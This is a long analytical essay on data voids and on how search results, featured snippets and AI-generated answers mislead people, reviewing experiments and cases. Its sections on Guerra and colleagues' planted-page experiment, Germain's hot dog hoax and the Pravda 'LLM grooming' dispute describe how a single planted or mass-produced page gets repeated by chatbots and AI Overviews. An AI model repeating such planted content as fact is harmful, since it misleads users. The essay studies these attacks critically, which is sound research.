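Gillard's votes rose from 317 to 489 out of 700 in the group with the pro-Gillard ranking, and Abbott's rose from 384 to 472 in the pro-Abbott group. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains to get 260 votes, then divided that total by the 701 votes the favored candidates had at the start. They call the result, 37.1%, "vote manipulation power".

In *Watching the watchers*, a critique for AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that the headline figure adds together two gains. No real manipulator could have both, because a search engine can favor only one candidate at a time. As a share of each group, the gains were 25% for Gillard and 13% for Abbott. Even with balanced results, 6% of people drifted toward Gillard. Allowing for that drift, each biased ranking moved about 18% or 19% of people, which is half the headline figure but still a lot for the order of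 the links alone.

The effect was much smaller when people knew the candidates. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson showed 2,150 undecided voters rankings that favored one of the three main contenders. By Zweig's calculation, the favored candidate gained between 2% and 4% of each group. On the original measure, the effect was 10.6%. It rose to 19.8%, which the paper's summary reports as "20%", after the researchers excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favored candidate. They argued that a search engine could identify such people and avoid showing them the biased ranking. But some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, so removing only those who moved the "wrong" way makes the rest look more persuaded than they were.

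Even a shift of 2% could decide a close election, though none of this shows that a search company has ever tried to cause one. According to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, a close replication of the original work, researchers have partly or fully replicated the effect many times. The paper also repeats the claim that people who notice the bias shift further than those who don't. The 2015 experiment offered thin evidence for that, since only 120 people noticed the bias and the margins of error for the two groups overlap. People who read more pages may also be more likely both to notice a bias and to be swayed by it.

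### Lists that are mostly wrong

A vote has no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether search leaves people better or worse informed. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) used medical questions that have correct answers. Sixty university students judged whether each of ten treatments helps, doesn't help or remains unproven. They saw no search results for two of the treatments, and for each of the others they saw ten results and could open the pages. The researchers had arranged for eight of those ten results to be right or eight to be wrong.

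Students judged 43% of the treatments correctly without any search results. They got 65% right when shown mostly correct results and 23% when shown mostly wrong ones, which is worse than guessing among three options. The share of answers that were the opposite of the truth nearly doubled. When the results were mostly wrong, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest.

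The order of the results mattered less than how many were correct. When eight of the ten were correct, accuracy was 70% with a correct result first and 59% with two wrong ones first, a difference that could be due to chance. When eight were wrong, accuracy was 23% either way. This is compatible with the election experiments, where people spent most of their time on the first of five pages of results, so the order largely determined what they read. In both cases, people seem to have adopted the view supported by most of what they saw. That is usually sensible, but in a data void, someone who opens several results may end up worse informed than someone who never searched.

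Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier study of a major search engine in which about 81% of the top ten results for questions about whether a treatment helps said that it did. If the treatment doesn't work, about eight of those ten results are wrong, which is close to the mix that their students saw.

### Searching to check a story

People often search because they doubt something they have read, and media literacy guides encourage this. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge them too.

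In the first experiment, which had 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search before judging an article were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In the next three experiments, each participant judged an article before and after searching. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points when the articles were new, by 6.6 points when a different group judged the same articles months later, and by 6.7 points for articles about COVID-19. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had initially recognized a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching.

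These before-and-after experiments had no group that answered twice without searching, so some people may have changed their minds only because they thought about the article again. The first and fifth experiments avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and the effect was largest in the fifth, at 10.7 points.

The fifth experiment also recorded people's Google results through a browser extension. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results contained at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This would fit the data void explanation, but Aslett and colleagues say it doesn't prove cause. The researchers decided at random who would search, but each person's results depended partly on what they typed.

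Search results depended heavily on how people worded their queries. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Much of the gap remained after the researchers removed the original article from the results. When people checked a false story warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of queries with that phrase returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" alone did. The phrase worked much like the planted terms that Golebiewski and boyd described, although these readers got it from the article they were checking.

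Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, reanalyzed 765 of these queries and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who correctly identified a false article made more queries (1.8 on average, against 1.5), used fewer words from the headline and got results from better sources. This is hard to turn into advice because people who already suspect a story may be more inclined to reword the query and keep looking. Elsweiler and colleagues also tried to teach better habits through the design of the search page, with little effect.

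Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, which was more than for false ones. The findings therefore don't show that people should stop checking what they read. Belief in true stories from low-quality sites rose most, by 23 points, presumably because people found other coverage that confirmed them. Searching seems to make people more likely to believe stories in general, so whether it helps depends on how many of the stories they check are true, and even the fact-checkers often disagreed about which were true.

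### A wrong answer in a box

Readers choose which results in a list to rely on, but a featured snippet is one result that the search engine has chosen for them. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) tested how snippets affected the answers of 96 people in the United Kingdom to four medical questions of the kind used in the earlier student experiment. Everyone answered each question before and after seeing a results page. The ordinary results were balanced between right and wrong answers, and three of the four pages also had a snippet at the top.

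| Top of the page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet contradicting the person's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

An incorrect featured snippet above a balanced list of results cut the share of correct answers by almost half. People also became more confident in their answers, as they did with every version of the page. The contradicting snippet appears harmless in the table only because it corrected some people and misled others. Among people who had been confident of their first answer, 43% changed it after seeing a snippet that contradicted it, compared with 16% of those who saw only ordinary results.

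The significance tests in the paper can't be right as printed. The test statistic for the wrong snippet is 226, but with 96 people this test can't produce a value above 96. The researchers apparently counted each answer ten times, once for each result the person rated. After dividing by ten, the effect of the wrong snippet is still far larger than chance would explain. The effect of the correct snippet still passes the usual significance threshold, but the changes in the other two rows don't.

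People also rated snippets as more credible than ordinary top results, 7.8 against 6.5 on an 11-point scale. They rated wrong snippets higher than correct ones, but the experiment used only one of each per question, so this may reflect the wording of a few texts. A more serious limitation is that participants couldn't open any pages, which was the most obvious way to discover that a snippet was wrong.

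A second experiment let participants click on results and used debatable topics, such as school uniforms. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) recruited 182 people without strong opinions and showed them a balanced list of results below a snippet that argued for or against. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a favorable snippet moved 0.55 points in favor, and those who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points against. The difference between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect. Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and about half of clicks were on the snippet.

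Many people gave thoughtful reasons for their views, and a few questioned the snippet's source, but they still tended to repeat its kind of argument. Of the 99 people who hadn't used that kind of argument before seeing the snippet, 32% used it afterward. The researchers compared this with the 14% they would expect if people picked among seven kinds at random. That comparison favors their hypothesis, because some arguments about school uniforms come to mind much more easily than others.

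### When the box and the links disagree

A snippet often repeats the content of the links below it, and then it may add little to their influence. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, used the Australian candidates again in a study of 421 Americans. When the links already favored one candidate, adding a box that favored the same one raised "vote manipulation power" from 44.1% to 48.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. The box did reduce the number of results people opened by 21%.

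A smaller experiment with 177 people, in which the links were balanced and only the box was biased, produced a shift of 38.6% on the same disputed measure. If about half of the participants preferred the promoted candidate at the start, that is a net shift of about 19% of all participants. The boxes were crude, and one began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." Participants' ratings of how trustworthy or likable the candidates were didn't change significantly, so some may have taken the box as a hint about a choice that meant nothing to them. This time noticing the bias did seem to protect people, but only 23 noticed it.

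In the last experiment, 1,138 people put questions to an imitation of Amazon's Alexa about two other Australian politicians. One spoken answer produced a shift of 43.8%, and six with the same slant produced 65.8%. The answers for the two sides were almost identical apart from the names, so their content can't explain the difference. But the participants knew almost nothing about either man and had no other source to consult. The Indian election suggests that the effect would be much smaller among people who already have opinions.

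### A generated answer that is wrong

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent study for generated answers. The researchers randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages and asked each of them one medical question. The first page showed ten live search results. The second added an imitation AI Overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked about the treatment directly. The third had the same overview and a chatbot, or "copilot", designed to teach people how to evaluate sources without answering the question for them.

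With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% with the false overview and 52.2% with the copilot. People shown the false overview were about as confident as those shown only links. The researchers suggest that the copilot may have offset some of the damage, but the nine-point gap between the false overview and the copilot is too small to confirm this in groups of this size. Nearly everyone tried the copilot, and many found it exasperating. People spent an average of three minutes talking to it, mostly before searching, and only 42% went on to open a result.

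The false overview misled people more on some subjects than on others. About two-thirds of the 85 people asked whether melatonin helps with jet lag had the page with a rigged overview, yet 89% of the 85 correctly said yes. Even if all the wrong answers, nine at most, came from the groups with the overview, more than four in five people in those groups answered correctly. Accuracy was far lower for the two treatments that don't work, at 42% and 33%. People favored positive information throughout. When they clicked on a result whose description gave a clear yes or no, they chose a yes 97% of the time. A false "yes" therefore matched both what readers hoped to find and many of the links, while a false "no" about melatonin contradicted both.

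### Who opens the links?

A reader who opens a source may discover that the answer is wrong. In the 2026 experiment, 85% of people with plain links opened at least one result, compared with 64% of those who also had an overview. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, and those who didn't were right 40% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the value of clicking, because the people with plain links clicked more and also had no false overview to mislead them.

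People were already clicking on search results less before AI Overviews. Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of 112 million queries in which users clicked the first result 26.0% of the time without a featured snippet and 19.6% with one. They also cite estimates that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 44% in 2016 to 65% in 2020.

Generated answers have further reduced clicks on search results. In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the number of searches without a click by 33%. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of visits to pages with a generated summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. But Pew compared different searches, and questions are much more likely to get an overview and may need fewer clicks anyway. The field experiment is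 therefore better evidence that the overviews themselves reduce clicks.

Pew also found that people clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Links to sources are supposed to make a generated answer easier to check, but at that rate hardly anyone will discover when a cited page doesn't support the sentence beside it.

Readers who don't click a link may still have checked the answer. One participant in the 2026 experiment said the descriptions under the links were enough to see what most of the websites contained. A reader who stops there saves time and loses nothing if the answer is correct, but can't tell in advance which answers need checking.

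### Are generated answers more persuasive than snippets?

The two sets of medical experiments don't suggest that wrong overviews mislead people more than wrong snippets do. About 66% of people were right with ordinary links in both 2022 and 2026. The wrong snippet lowered that by 33 points and the wrong overview by 23. But people in the snippet experiment couldn't open pages and had to look at the box, while in the overview experiment only people who asked for an overview saw the false answer. The margin of error around the 23 points runs from about 8 to 37. The true effects could be equal, or either could be larger.

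Generated answers might still persuade more outside the laboratory. The overview in the experiment gave a short answer to a yes-or-no question, which is what snippets do best. A real overview can tailor its explanation to a complicated query and combine several sources to support it, and a chatbot can respond to objections. The experiment didn't test whether these abilities make answers more persuasive.

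It is also unclear whether generated answers reach more people than snippets do. AI Overviews have a huge audience, but most of those people were probably already seeing snippets. Bink and colleagues (2022) reported that snippets appeared on 13% to 27% of searches, and the rate Xu and colleagues found for overviews falls within that range. Overviews may still reach more people, because they can answer questions that no single passage on the web answers. There is stronger evidence that people click less. On current evidence, a wrong generated answer is probably about as convincing as a wrong snippet, but fewer of its readers will look any further.

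An experiment would settle the question if it showed different people the same claim as an ordinary first result, a featured snippet or a generated answer, with the same links underneath that they could open. Neither of the experiments on medical snippets and overviews did this. The 2022 experiment never showed the snippet's text as an ordinary top result, so it couldn't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being first.

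Such an experiment would also need to show people some correct answers. In the 2022 data, wrong snippets reduced the number of correct answers people gave by about twice as much as correct snippets increased it, so snippets would have had to be right more than about two-thirds of the time to improve accuracy overall. The same calculation can't be done for AI Overviews from the 2026 experiment, because every direct answer its overview gave was false.

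## What does a generated answer do in a data void?

Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024. Within about two weeks, it had to explain why one overview had recommended eating rocks in response to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalls that the overview cited geologists at Berkeley and recommended at least one small rock a day. Another overview suggested using glue to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza.

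The question of how many rocks a person should eat led into a data void, a term Google itself used. Practically nobody had searched for an answer before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discuss the question. One page that addressed it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google said the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites on the subject.

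A generated answer can therefore mislead people even when it reports its source correctly. Someone who opened the article would probably have recognized the joke, but the overview restated it in the same serious tone as other advice. Google's featured snippets had made similar mistakes, such as presenting a Monty Python joke as fact, but a snippet at least kept the original wording.

The glue answer had a different cause. Plenty of cooks have written about pizza, so the question did not lead into a data void, but the system used a joke instead of a better page. Google said that some overviews had picked up sarcastic posts from discussion forums, which are often a good source of first-hand advice.

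Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake. It said that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and that some people seemed to be inventing nonsensical searches to provoke errors. This is a good reason to distrust collections of screenshots. Google's point that the failing queries were rare is less reassuring, because almost every query that leads into a data void is rare, but there are a great many of them. Google also reported violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview. That rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking those policies.

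Google soon restricted overviews on nonsensical queries and limited their use of satire. Researchers had to create data voids to measure how generated answers handle them more generally.

### One planted page in each void

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 56 artificial data voids. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology that nobody had written about, and modeled them on Golebiewski and boyd's five kinds of void. For breaking news, they attached a made-up claim to a real event, for example that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow 2026 were always red. For new terms, they coined phrases such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", meaning places without sensors or tracking. One of the conspiracy theories was that governments use 5G towers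 to push people into rural areas. The researchers discarded claims that might harm anyone who came across them, including an invented medical regimen.

The researchers published one web page about each claim, then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claim. They asked each system a neutral question, an excited one and a skeptical one, which produced 504 responses. They counted the planted page as successful if a response cited it, used its content without a link, or listed it as a source without using its content.

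The planted page succeeded in 156 responses, or 31%: 144 cited it, five used it without a link and seven only listed it. Success depended heavily on where the page was hosted. The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old and 21 on new sites that they had submitted to Google. They put the other 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover, and none of those pages appeared in a response.

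| System | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |

Without the 15 pages that never appeared, the success rate rises to 42.3%. This figure better measures what happens once a search engine has discovered a planted page, because the 31% depends partly on how many undiscovered pages the researchers included.

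The choice of system probably matters, though a user who doesn't know where the planted page is can't tell which system to choose. ChatGPT picked up the planted page half as often as Gemini when the page was on the established site, but three times as often when it was on a new site. The exact percentages are uncertain because each column has only about 20 claims. Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference among the three systems overall, and concluded that users can't reliably protect themselves by switching. However, their statistical model treated the effect of the site as the same for every system, so it couldn't detect the reversal between ChatGPT and Gemini.

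The writing on the page seemed to matter much less. Most of the pages had features that the researchers expected to attract citations, and ten did not. The researchers found no significant difference in citation between the two groups, and their analysis ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds. Rewriting product descriptions did work in the experiment by Kong and colleagues, but there nearly identical products competed with each other. A planted page in a data void has few or no competitors, so the two results don't conflict.

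Breaking-news claims succeeded most often and conspiracy theories least often. The odds of success were about twelve times as high for breaking news, comparable to the difference between a 10% and a 58% chance. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a false claim about breaking news can be attached to a real event, while a question that sounds conspiratorial may make the model more cautious. The experiment couldn't confirm either explanation.

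The low rate for conspiracy theories is encouraging, because some of ordinary search's most notorious failures were on questions such as "did the Holocaust happen?" The breaking-news result is harder to apply to real emergencies. For ethical reasons, the researchers mostly used events such as exhibitions, conferences and funding announcements, which attract less reporting than a shooting. The one exception was an absurd claim about an acrylic-nails company and the Epstein files, a heavily covered story. The planted page succeeded in only 11% of responses about that claim. Heavy coverage may have kept the page out of the other answers, but one claim is very little evidence for that.

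### Citing a page without endorsing it

A response that says "one website claims this, but no other source confirms it" counts as a success in this experiment, although it might leave the reader better informed. Guerra and colleagues therefore looked for warnings or hedges, such as "not yet confirmed", in the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, and found them in 40 (26.8%).

The other 109 responses used the page's content without expressing doubt nearby. They make up 22% of all 504 responses, which is a better estimate of how often a planted page could have misled someone than 31% is. Even 22% may be too high, because some of the pages also contained accurate material. One described "dual-proof login", an invented name for logging in with two forms of verification, and an answer could have cited that page while explaining the method correctly.

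The researchers expected skeptical questions to protect users, but concluded that they helped only weakly. Their published counts cover 168 responses for each wording.

| Wording of the question | Page only listed | Page used, with a warning | Page used, no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 8 | 42 | 52 (31%) |
| Excited | 2 | 14 | 41 | 57 (34%) |
| Skeptical | 3 | 18 | 26 | 47 (28%) |

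Skeptical wording made warnings considerably more common but barely changed how often the planted page appeared, and that small drop could be due to chance. Together, these effects reduced the share of responses that used the page without a warning from 25% to 15%. This is a worthwhile gain for a few extra words. However, most responses that used the page still had no warning, and the people who most need one won't word their questions skeptically because they have no doubts.

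Using a manipulator's wording in a question also seems to help the manipulation succeed. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%. Aslett and colleagues had seen something similar with ordinary search when people copied words from the false article they were checking.

Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about each claim to confirm that it fell into a data void. For most kinds of void, they kept the claim only if ChatGPT searched the web and reported little or no information. ChatGPT could therefore report the lack of information while these voids were empty. Once a single page existed, ChatGPT cited or listed it in 30% of its responses. An empty void may be safer than one with a single bad page, because the system has nothing to repeat.

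The researchers didn't collect ordinary search results for comparison, so the experiment does not show that generated answers handle data voids worse than ordinary search does. An ordinary search for "algorithmic sanctuary zones" would probably have listed the planted page near the top too. Guerra and colleagues argue that a list of links is safer because readers can see an odd mix of blogs and forums and notice that no reputable source is there. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers, and earlier experiments found that people often trust whatever claim appears in most of the results.

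The researchers also planted no pages on well-covered subjects, so they can't say how much of the 31% is due to the void. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would be difficult, because success varied widely between claims even within the voids. They recorded only whether the planted page appeared, so the other 69% of responses could include wrong answers from other causes. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

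### A hot dog champion

A joke that anyone could check can fill a data void. In February 2026, Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. In it, he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked about it.

He also made up several traffic police officers who were skilled with Hula-Hoops. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for them while recording a podcast with him, an AI Overview said that Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland had used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents.

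Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's hot dog title by writing about a later contest in Paris, but the system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article about the hoax. The BBC article said the claim was false, but it also repeated it. Something similar had happened with featured snippets, when Google took the claim that Obama was king of the United States from an article ridiculing it. If Germain is right, the first person to fill a void may gain an advantage, and even articles correcting the claim can add to it.

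These stunts are weaker evidence than a planned experiment, because reporters have less reason to write about failed attempts. They also lack a comparison with ordinary search, which would probably have returned Germain's page for the same question. He argues that generated answers differ from search because readers may not notice where a claim came from, whereas they may suspect bias if they read on his own website that he is the best at eating hot dogs.

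Germain was more concerned about the serious cases he found while reporting the story. One generated answer about a medical product drew on a fake study that the company had put online, and some answers about personal finance came from sponsored articles. People also search for these topics far more often than for hot dog champions.

### A football player who wasn't on the team

A criminal case in Oregon involves a more personal kind of data void, the name of someone few people have written about. In August, prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice with wire fraud and conspiracy, according to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026). Love allegedly met most of the victims through dating apps, often claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers, and persuaded women to put money into investments that didn't exist.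 Investigators have identified 26 victims and traced about $1.3 million.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his false posts on social media. Citing the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Dupré also reports that Love had shared screenshots of an AI Overview describing him as a wide receiver for the team.

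The official documents support a weaker claim than the headline. The quoted passage mentions search engines as well as AI and says the error happened "occasionally". The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention search engines or AI, but describes a lavish lifestyle, invented account balances and video calls with a man posing as Love's financial adviser. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews launched. Nothing in these accounts shows that a generated answer persuaded any particular woman to pay.

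The charges against Daejon Love are still allegations. CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that he was later indicted for wire fraud conspiracy. NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026) said in October that he would remain in custody until his trial in December.

If the court document is right, the case shows how a data void can defeat a sensible precaution. The women doubted what a man had told them and looked for independent evidence, but some of what they found came from him. No sports reporter would have written that Daejon Love did not play for the 49ers, just as historians rarely list presidents who were not in the Ku Klux Klan. The team's roster could have settled the matter, but only if a person or system checked it and noticed that his name was missing.

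A screenshot of an AI Overview looks like confirmation from Google, which a link can't easily offer. A link to Love's own Instagram page, for example, would have been poor evidence that he played football.

### Did Russia groom the chatbots?

The longest argument about data voids in generated answers concerns Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network in 33% of answers. That October, academic researchers reported a rate of 5% and disagreed with NewsGuard about the cause.

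The network, called Pravda, consists of about 150 websites. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, says it publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, copied from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, believes the network aims to influence search engines and AI models more than human readers. NewsGuard and others call this "LLM grooming". The term covers two routes. A language model might be trained on the articles, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web.

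NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, and several repeated as fact the story of Jepp Hansen, one of Sadeghi's examples. Hansen was supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot who died in a Russian missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, but Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Before the story spread, the name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so a chatbot that searched for it would have found little except propaganda.

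In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a false claim.

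Links to Pravda appeared only with certain kinds of question. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 responses to these had a link. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, including whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and 14 of the 160 responses to these had a link. The last five were about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 responses to these had a link.

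Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the links better than grooming did. They argued that if the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

### Why one count was 33% and the other 5%

The two groups may have counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to debunk it, while Sadeghi says the chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because NewsGuard's report did not include its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying the answers.

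The academic team's rules were lenient, since they counted a response as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim. They excluded about ten responses with Pravda links that treated the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports", although a reader could easily conclude from these that the story might be true. But the rules can't explain most of the gap. Even if every response with a Pravda link counted as a failure, including those that warned about the claim, the total would be 51 of 416, or 12%.

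The rest of the gap must come mainly from differences in the questions and the chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, in effect requesting a fact-check. NewsGuard's testers posed as people such as voters or concerned parents. Alyukov and colleagues say the testers also used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Someone who asks what Jepp Hansen was doing in Ukraine already assumes that he exists, and a chatbot may be more likely to accept that assumption than if it were asked directly whether he existed.

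NewsGuard also tested more than twice as many chatbots as the academic team. Sadeghi's published screenshots of false answers come from Mistral, You.com and Meta, none of which the academic team tested. If those systems were worse than the rest, they would have raised NewsGuard's average rate of false answers.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general. The 416 responses answer only 13 questions, each accounting for almost 8% of the total, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. If the researchers had replaced one question that no chatbot got wrong with one that all four got wrong, their headline figure would have more than doubled. NewsGuard chose its questions from a database of known falsehoods, so its 33% is also a failure rate on hard cases.

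Language may matter too, because a subject with thousands of good pages in English may be close to a data void in Gaelic. The academic team asked its questions only in English. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish in a January 2025 test, and that other testers found them especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic and in Nordic languages such as Finnish and Danish.

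### Voids that someone makes on purpose

A data void and manipulation can both explain the same case, because a manipulator can create a void by inventing something. Nobody had reported on a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen, because he didn't exist. The invented name was also the search term that led to the lie, like the strategic new terms that Golebiewski and boyd described.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately, but they doubt that Pravda does. They would expect someone exploiting voids to concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week doesn't need to target obscure topics to fill data voids, because some of its articles will be the only ones on their subject.

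They also argue that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. That is probably true of people who choose their own questions, but less true of people who have just read a post about a dead Danish pilot, because the post gives them the specific question.

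The evidence on grooming is weaker than either side suggests, because links show only what a chatbot found while searching. A model that learned a false claim during training could repeat it without linking to anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers the academic team found, and it never linked to Pravda. It might have learned those claims in training, found them on other websites or guessed. Its answers to the same question also differed 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. Guessing would explain that inconsistency better than successful grooming would, but the researchers didn't test the possible causes separately.

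Copilot produced 28 of the 34 responses with Pravda links, which was about 27% of all its responses, but it seldom supported the false claims. Counting only links would make Copilot the worst of the four, while counting only false claims would make Gemini the worst.

Later tests support part of each side's case. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda's websites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sources. Sadeghi concludes that blocking particular sites is not enough once a story has spread. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells AI companies corrections of false claims. But the same pattern appeared in ordinary search, where new pages can replace those a search engine removes.

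The experiment by Guerra and colleagues showed that one planted page can be enough, without a network of 150 sites. This supports the academic team's view that scarcity matters more than volume. It also makes that view less reassuring, because if scarcity is the main weakness, a manipulator needs far fewer resources than Russia has.

### Old and new conspiracy theories

Many searches about conspiracy theories lead into a partial void, where good pages exist on the general subject but few respond to the particular accusation in the query. *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) describes an audit of such searches by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam. For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google results for queries about two theories and compared the AI Overviews with the links.

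According to the older theory, which dates from the 1990s, the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", part of a secret program to change the weather or climate. The newer one concerns "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea in which people live close to shops, schools and other services. Conspiracy theorists say it is really a plan to monitor and control residents.

Overviews for conspiratorial searches about chemtrails and 15-minute cities generally rejected the theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. For chemtrails, they rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory at all. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Some overviews promoted parts of the theory while also debunking it.

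The difference between the two subjects fits the idea of a data void. Scientists and journalists have had about thirty years to answer claims about chemtrails, and Google demoted problematic results after researchers criticized it in 2015. Reliable writers have had much less time to respond to each new accusation about 15-minute cities. Searches that hinted at belief in the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation", also produced notably different overviews from plain searches such as "15-minute cities".

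But deciding what counts as a false balance requires judgment. The researchers' example is an overview for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", which said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". This could support a conspiracy theory, but it could also be a fair summary of ordinary concerns about cities full of sensors. A planning student could have typed the same query, which may be why it didn't produce a warning. A question about governments using 5G towers to move people is easier to identify as conspiratorial, even for a system that has never encountered the claim.

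A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, a news site where academics write about their research, that overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content to the words in a query. In the audit, conspiratorial searches also returned links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, but a reader could at least see that a stranger had posted the video. An overview can attribute the stranger's accusation to "critics" without indicating who they are or whether they have any evidence.

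## Are generated answers more accurate than the results they replace?

In the May 2024 blog post explaining the rock-eating advice, Google said its tests had found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, but it didn't say how accurate either was. Stone Temple rated 97.4% of snippets and related answers as accurate in a 2017 test, while Lurie and Mulligan judged 16% of their snippets about members of Congress likely to mislead. If AI Overviews only match snippets, they could therefore be wrong or misleading about once in forty answers or once in six, depending on the questions.

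To test the claim, someone would have to take a representative sample of searches, save the overview, the snippet and the top links for each, and ask people who know the subject to rate their accuracy. The sample would need to include searches that returned only an overview or only a snippet, because overviews answer many questions that never got a snippet, and some of those questions are probably harder. Nobody outside Google seems to have run this test, but several studies cover parts of it.

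### When the two boxes disagree

Hu and colleagues came closest to answering this question. In April 2025 they asked Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, taken or adapted from queries people had typed into Bing. An AI Overview appeared on 84% of the results pages and a featured snippet on 32.5%. For the 322 pages with both, they judged by hand whether the two answers were consistent.

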